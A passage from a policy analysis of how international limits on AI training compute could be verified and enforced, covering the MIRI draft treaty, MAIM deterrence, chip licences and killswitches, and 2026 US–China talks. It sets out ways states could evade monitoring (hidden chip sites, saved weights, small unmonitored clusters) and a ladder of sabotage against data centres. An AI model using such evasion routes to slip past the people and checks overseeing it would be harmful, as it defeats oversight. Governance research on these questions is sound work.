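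Developers also use a lot of computing power after the initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results. Generating those attempts is a form of inference, so a meter that only separates training from inference could misclassify it. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time for each question. The sample rule would miss much of this computing unless it counted everything that went into a model, and it would not limit how many copies a state could run.

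The most serious difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. Other estimates go as high as 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. The high figures describe how much less computing developers need to match an older model, and some of that reduction may come from learning from better models that already exist.

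The table shows how many H100s would be needed for 100 days to match what a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could achieve at the start:

| Yearly reduction in computing needed | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 10-fold | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 60-fold | 29,000 | 480 | 8 |

The bottom right figure is probably unrealistic, because nobody knows whether such rapid savings could continue for two years or apply to the most advanced abilities. Even at the lowest rate, a state could match the original run after two years with a ninth of the chips, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall this way.

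Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to cover more and smaller sites. The sample violation would involve 3,200 chips, or 0.16 per cent of a register of two million, well below the 0.5 per cent that might be missing for innocent reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, limits training and also restricts some AI research.

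Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences before others catch up. They mention limiting chip production and large experiments as a costly way to gain more time. Their view seems right for a limit based on computing alone. It also means a treaty's success would depend on what governments did with the extra time.

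### Would better monitoring reveal more secrets?

Inspecting a data centre involves the same trade-off between transparency and security as inspecting weapons. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that AI could make this trade-off worse over time. It considers a US–Chinese agreement much like the sample rule, meant to warn each side of the other's large runs.

To check a run, inspectors might need to know how many chips a state has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The answers could also show how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. A series of even brief reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable its equipment is. Analysts could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published research.

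Better AI would help inspectors find violations, but it would also help them work out secrets from the same data. A state would also have to consider what a rival might learn from stored reports years later, with more powerful tools. Withholding information leaves inspectors less certain, and opponents of the treaty at home can then demand more intrusive checks.

Privacy-preserving designs could allow some verification without exposing a state's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe trusted data centres where the inspected state could send in its code and weights, but only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" could leave. Both sides would guard the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. This method provides evidence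 of how a known site uses its chips but does not detect hidden sites.

These designs protect the contents of a run better than they protect its timing and scale. Daily results from 50 sites would give a rival 18,250 data points a year about when and where a state was using its chips. A single monthly result for the whole country would give only 12, but it could arrive too late to stop a 29-day run. It might be better for sealed equipment to check every site continuously and release information only when something looked wrong. The state would then reveal little in normal times, though each false alarm would expose more.

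War on the Rocks calls for the inspected state to be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but considers it unproven that any system could do this against a hostile government. It also points out that monitoring cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A state that expects a lasting advantage from reaching advanced AI first has little reason to warn its rival, however well the monitoring equipment protects its secrets.

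### Lessons from earlier treaties

Wan, Miars and colleagues worked with the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, using its arms control database to study what an AI treaty might copy. In *Trust but Quantify*, they scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at 59, while the 2015 deal with Iran scored 49 and the convention banning biological weapons scored 19. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged only 14 points more than the others, and the researchers think political conditions explain the exceptions better than the weapons' danger does.

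The scores depend on weights the researchers chose and measure what a treaty provides for rather than whether it worked. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting duties and agreed triggers for inspections more readily than deep access to models and data. That may be realistic, but detecting undeclared work at known sites under the sample rule requires fairly deep access.

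Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-party treaties nearly always rely on the parties' own inspectors, while almost half of the mechanisms in treaties with more parties use inspectors from an international body. They recommend a new organisation for AI that would monitor data continuously and send inspectors when it found something unusual. Certain readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. The need for such an accusation has left challenge inspections for chemical weapons unused.

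Automatic triggers would need a very low rate of false alarms. If 200 data centres each underwent one test a day and one test in 1,000 gave a false alarm, inspectors would have to investigate 73 innocent cases a year. At one in 10,000, they would have to investigate about seven. Each investigation would need people who understood both the hardware and the training methods. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

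## Stopping a violation of an AI agreement

Even if sealed equipment raised a correct alarm on the first day of a prohibited training run, governments would still have to agree that the run was a violation and get the chips switched off. The time they have to do this depends mainly on how many chips the violator uses.

### How long a prohibited run takes

If a run needs *C* operations and a state has *N* chips that each do *s* useful operations a second, the run takes

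$$t = \frac{C}{N \times s}$$

If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10,000 chips about 290 days, 100,000 chips about 29 days and a million chips about 3 days. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to roughly a third each year. With one year of progress at that rate, 10,000 chips could reach the same ability in about 96 days and 100,000 chips in less than 10.

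The table compares this with some decisions in nuclear cases.

| Nuclear decision | Time | Runs that 100,000 chips could finish meanwhile | The same after a threefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback of UN sanctions, from complaint to penalty | 30 days | 1 | 3 |
| North Korea, from first evidence to the IAEA Board's finding | About 9 months | 9 | 28 |
| Iran, from the exposure of Natanz to the Board's finding | 37 months | 38 | 116 |

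If a violator had 10,000 chips, governments could take as long as the Board did in the North Korean case and still have about two weeks to respond. Even snapback would come a day too late against a violator with 100,000 chips.

The comparison is a little unfair because the nuclear institutions were sometimes slow only because they had time. But the Security Council acted quickly against North Korea only after the violation had succeeded.

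Stopping a training run is physically easy, because cutting the power halts it at once. However, developers save copies of the weights at intervals, and a saved copy, like partly enriched uranium, preserves the work already done. If inspectors cut the power on day 20 of a 29-day run and the state had hidden a copy, 10,000 chips at a secret site could finish the run in about 90 days. To stop the violation for good, other governments would have to keep the state from finding enough chips to resume.

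### The limits in a draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, published a full treaty text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has four main numerical limits:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
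- No one may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- A run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval beforehand from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored building.

The ban on new models starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the sample rule. Some existing models exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The MIRI researchers set the limit low because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Crossing it would therefore be an early warning, like opening an illegal uranium mine under the 1946 plan, and other governments might still have time to stop the violator before it reached anything catastrophic.

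States would have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips, move them into declared buildings where necessary and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep ownership of the chips and continue running existing models.

The MIRI draft estimates that 16 H100s, the largest group that may stay unmonitored, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. These times follow from its assumptions that the chips work with eight-bit numbers, which an H100 can process at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieve half that speed. Together, the 16 chips would do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The estimate is cautious, because at the slower rate used for the 10²⁶ run, they would need 18 days and about five years.

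The researchers give no such figure for further training of existing models. At the chip speed they use, 16 chips, costing about $500,000 at 2025 prices, would pass that limit in 73 days. Someone could therefore break the rule without owning a group of chips large enough to be monitored, provided the model fitted into the chips' memory. This is a real gap because developers have already released the weights of many large models. Lowering the limit on unmonitored chips to eight would only double the time.

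More efficient training would weaken the other limit too. If training became three times as efficient, 16 chips could match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight months. After a second threefold gain, they could do it in 81 days. To prevent this, the treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, spreads it across many small sites or improves AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

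The MIRI researchers accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without a research ban the computing limits would not last. The ban would also be the hardest part of the agreement to verify. They estimate that leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of, but a small team looking for a different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers.

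Hidden chips are a more immediate problem. The researchers think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. At their training speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

### Who could act under the draft

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make the main decisions. A Technical Body would run the register and the inspections. Its director could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

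A dispute would go through these steps:

1. A government tells another that it suspects a violation. The accused must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
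4. Protective Actions can include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

Inspectors could enter a suspected site six days after the complaint, plus however long the Council took. That would be very fast for arms control, but six days is already half the time that 1,000 hidden chips need to pass the limit.

The Council also decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection on its own soil. The MIRI researchers model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention and compare their Council to the IAEA's Board, but no single state has a veto under the Convention or on the Board.

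American and Chinese intelligence agencies would partly make up for this. Each would receive everything the Technical Body learned, and inspectors would stay permanently at declared sites. A government could also take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" without waiting for the Council. In effect, the treaty would give the two powers a quick joint procedure against everyone else, but each would have to rely on its own threats to restrain the other. Henry Wallace expected much the same of the great powers in 1946.

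The MIRI draft does more than most threats of force to reassure states that comply. Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, parties must first try measures such as sanctions. The attacker must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not seek territory or regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

That last promise is hard to believe if the target has nuclear weapons. The bombing of reactors and enrichment plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran never carried a risk of nuclear retaliation. The Council is also supposed to review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

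A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and hand over or disable its larger groups of chips during that time. This would close the loophole North Korea used, if the state complied. Otherwise, 100,000 chips could finish twelve training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP before the notice expired, so other governments would need to secure the chips in the first weeks.

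The researchers also considered destroying the world's AI chips, which might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more because a violator would have to rebuild the industry. They decided against it to keep the benefits of existing AI. They wrote that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put less trust in treaties. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They think a pause without verification would be unenforceable and that states would break a treaty unless they feared force. In their view, rivals can restrain one another through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect others to sabotage its project.

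They reason that if a state builds superintelligence, it may be able to dominate every other country if it keeps control of it, and it endangers everyone if it doesn't. Rivals have a strong motive to intervene in both cases, and a large data centre is easy to damage and hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers might still get in. A government that understands this should expect its project to fail and so not attempt it.

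The possible measures form a ladder:

1. spying on the developer
2. secretly degrading the training run
3. openly attacking the data centre or its power supply through computer networks
4. attacking it physically
5. threatening targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want rivals to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They also want rivals to build large data centres far from cities.

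The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. MAIM, however, depends on acting before the rival succeeds, so the time condition applies to it in full. MAIM meets the condition by removing almost all of the judgment time, since a government that trusts its own intelligence does not have to persuade a board or a council. The government can also prepare the sabotage in advance.

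### Can rivals see enough to deter each other?

The United States trusted its own intelligence about Iraq in 2003 and was wrong. Several critics think intelligence about AI could be wrong too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, at a much lower cost than comparable American models. A breakthrough might also come too fast for spies to report it, or happen at one of many scattered laboratories.

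False alarms and missed threats could both be dangerous. The United States might sabotage a stockpile of chips that China was building for an ordinary cloud computing service, or it might miss a new method that gave China a decisive lead.

False alarms could outnumber correct detections. In a hypothetical case, a rival country has 100 large data centre projects, two of which are bids for dominance. Intelligence agencies would recognise 80 per cent of such bids but would also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the other projects. On average, they would suspect 1.6 real bids and 4.9 innocent projects. If they sabotaged every project they suspected, about three-quarters of their targets would be innocent.

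Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to admit inspectors, because a government that can show its data centre only runs consumer services is less likely to have it sabotaged. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether the project was acceptable. AI Frontiers replies that these inspection tools do not exist and may come too late. Human inspectors could start sooner, but then MAIM would need much the same verification as a treaty.

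Rivals also need a clear red line, so that each knows what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Even a tenfold speed-up could fit a decade of progress into a year. But such research could run on chips a company already owns, without a new building or an enormous training run. A limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP is cruder, but both sides could tell what it prohibited.

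A state gains little by staying within the rules if a vague line leaves it unsure which projects are safe from attack. AI Frontiers describes how this could end in a rush to strike first, since each government fears being attacked once it seems close to superintelligence and so has a reason to attack earlier. Spying could add to the tension, because secrets that reveal a rival's progress could also help the spying country catch up.

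*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also counts escalation as a drawback of deterrence, but points out that an unrestrained race would raise the same danger. It argues that deterrence could gain time for technical safety work, though probably not for long, since better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier. Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are more doubtful about deterrence as a whole.

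Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, responded to the critics by restating the prediction behind MAIM, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If they are right, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone recommends it, and governments can only choose how carefully to manage it. This is a strong reason to agree on red lines and inspections, but a weaker reason to expect deterrence to hold without them, because a government willing to attack can still misjudge when to do so.

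### Stopping chips before a verdict

Some designs would halt a run, or make it harder, before governments had agreed on what happened. The table compares three of these designs with an international body like the IAEA.

| Design | Who could trigger it | How fast | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that need renewed licences | Whoever issues the licences | When the current licence expires | Disabling a rival's economy |
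| Chips in jointly watched sites | Inspectors, or the country hosting the site | Minutes to hours | Spying, or seizure by the host |
| Supply cut-offs | Chip makers and their governments | Months to years | Holding back a commercial rival |
| An IAEA-style body | Its member states | Weeks to years | Shielding an ally by delay |

Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that keep working only if they regularly receive a new digital signature. They think a software update could adapt the H100's existing security features for this, though they do not claim the result would be perfectly secure. The MIRI draft discusses a stronger version, in which a chip needs approval from several governments. Another option is a "killswitch" that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's large groups of chips. The MIRI researchers left both out of the treaty text but consider them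 possible additions. They expect chips secure enough for remote control to take another two to five years to develop.

Licences have the same advantage as snapback, because the penalty takes effect if governments fail to agree. How well they work depends on how long each one lasts. With 30-day licences, a state could start a 29-day run on 100,000 chips just after a renewal and finish before the licence expired. With weekly licences, it could complete about a quarter of the run. After a threefold gain in efficiency it could complete almost three-quarters, and after a second such gain it could finish the whole run in just over three days. To stop the violator from completing more than a tenth of the run, a licence could last no more than 2.9 days at first. After one threefold gain the limit would be about a day, and after two it would be less than eight hours.

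The number of governments that must approve a renewal also matters. Suppose each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the time, through error or to gain an advantage. If the United States and China both have to approve, about 10 per cent of renewals will fail without good reason, which means about five shutdowns a year with weekly licences. If approval from any three of five governments is enough, and they decide independently, a wrongful shutdown will occur about once in 16 years. But a violator that was one of the five would then need approval from only two others to keep its chips running.

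A wrongful shutdown would do less harm if it affected only training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips could require separate permission for training, so that hospitals and banks could keep using finished models. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, stopping a run on 100,000 chips for three days would cost about $14 million. That is tolerable for an occasional mistake, so it is reasonable to stop a suspected run before settling the dispute. But some kinds of training look much like ordinary use, so a violator might be able to keep training with permission only to use finished models.

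At a jointly watched site, inspectors could cut the power. The MIRI draft requires chips to be off whenever the Technical Body cannot verify what they are doing. But the state could expel the inspectors just as quickly. The American consultants of 1946 saw the same weakness in guarding nuclear plants. MIRI's researchers mention putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. The owner would have to trust the host, and might lose its chips in a dispute unrelated to the treaty.

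Cutting off supplies would have almost no effect on a run already under way. If chips last four years and wear out at a steady rate, a state that cannot buy replacements loses only 2 per cent in 29 days. A cut-off is more useful against a state that has 10,000 chips and wants 100,000. It is also the easiest design to start with, because so few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. But the United States already uses chip controls to stay ahead of China, so China would have little reason to regard a cut-off as a neutral penalty and would have a strong incentive to build its own factories.

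An international body could make such decisions fairer, but not necessarily faster. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and noted that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported an AI organisation similar to the IAEA. A body that had to reach a verdict before anyone acted would probably be too slow to stop a 29-day training run. It would be more useful for deciding whether the chips could start again after an automatic halt.

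An NPT-style treaty would also have to specify who may own powerful chips. Under the MIRI draft, only parties to the treaty could have large groups of them, and only under supervision. This access resembles the NPT's right to peaceful nuclear energy and gives states a reason to join. The draft might also cause the same resentment as the NPT's two classes of states, since the United States and China would control the Council.

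### Official positions in 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general, and the Chinese government called the talks the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

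In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side would use the channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). The announced terms include no inspections or penalties. The channel could speed up detection and judgment after an accident, when both sides want the facts known quickly, but a government deliberately breaking a limit would not use it to report itself. MIRI's researchers suggest such a channel as an early step, along with advance notice of large training runs, but the two governments have not announced any arrangement for such notice.

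Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and would not limit AI training. Neither outlet reports a result from the dialogue's own November round.

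Within the United States, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The auditor would provide some verification, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal penalties.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The evaluators could tell outsiders what a company was doing, but neither promise came with a penalty for breaking it. Alexandr Wang, who had helped develop the idea of MAIM, published an essay on 22 November that warned against a "handover" of society to AI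 and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he said AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching. An international inspectorate is unlikely while that remains American policy.

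The United States enforces one limit on AI abroad, its export controls on chips. VOA reports that the US allows some sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that restrictions on advanced chips would continue. These controls have legal force, but Washington sets them alone and can change them at any time. China has not agreed to them and gets nothing in return for complying.
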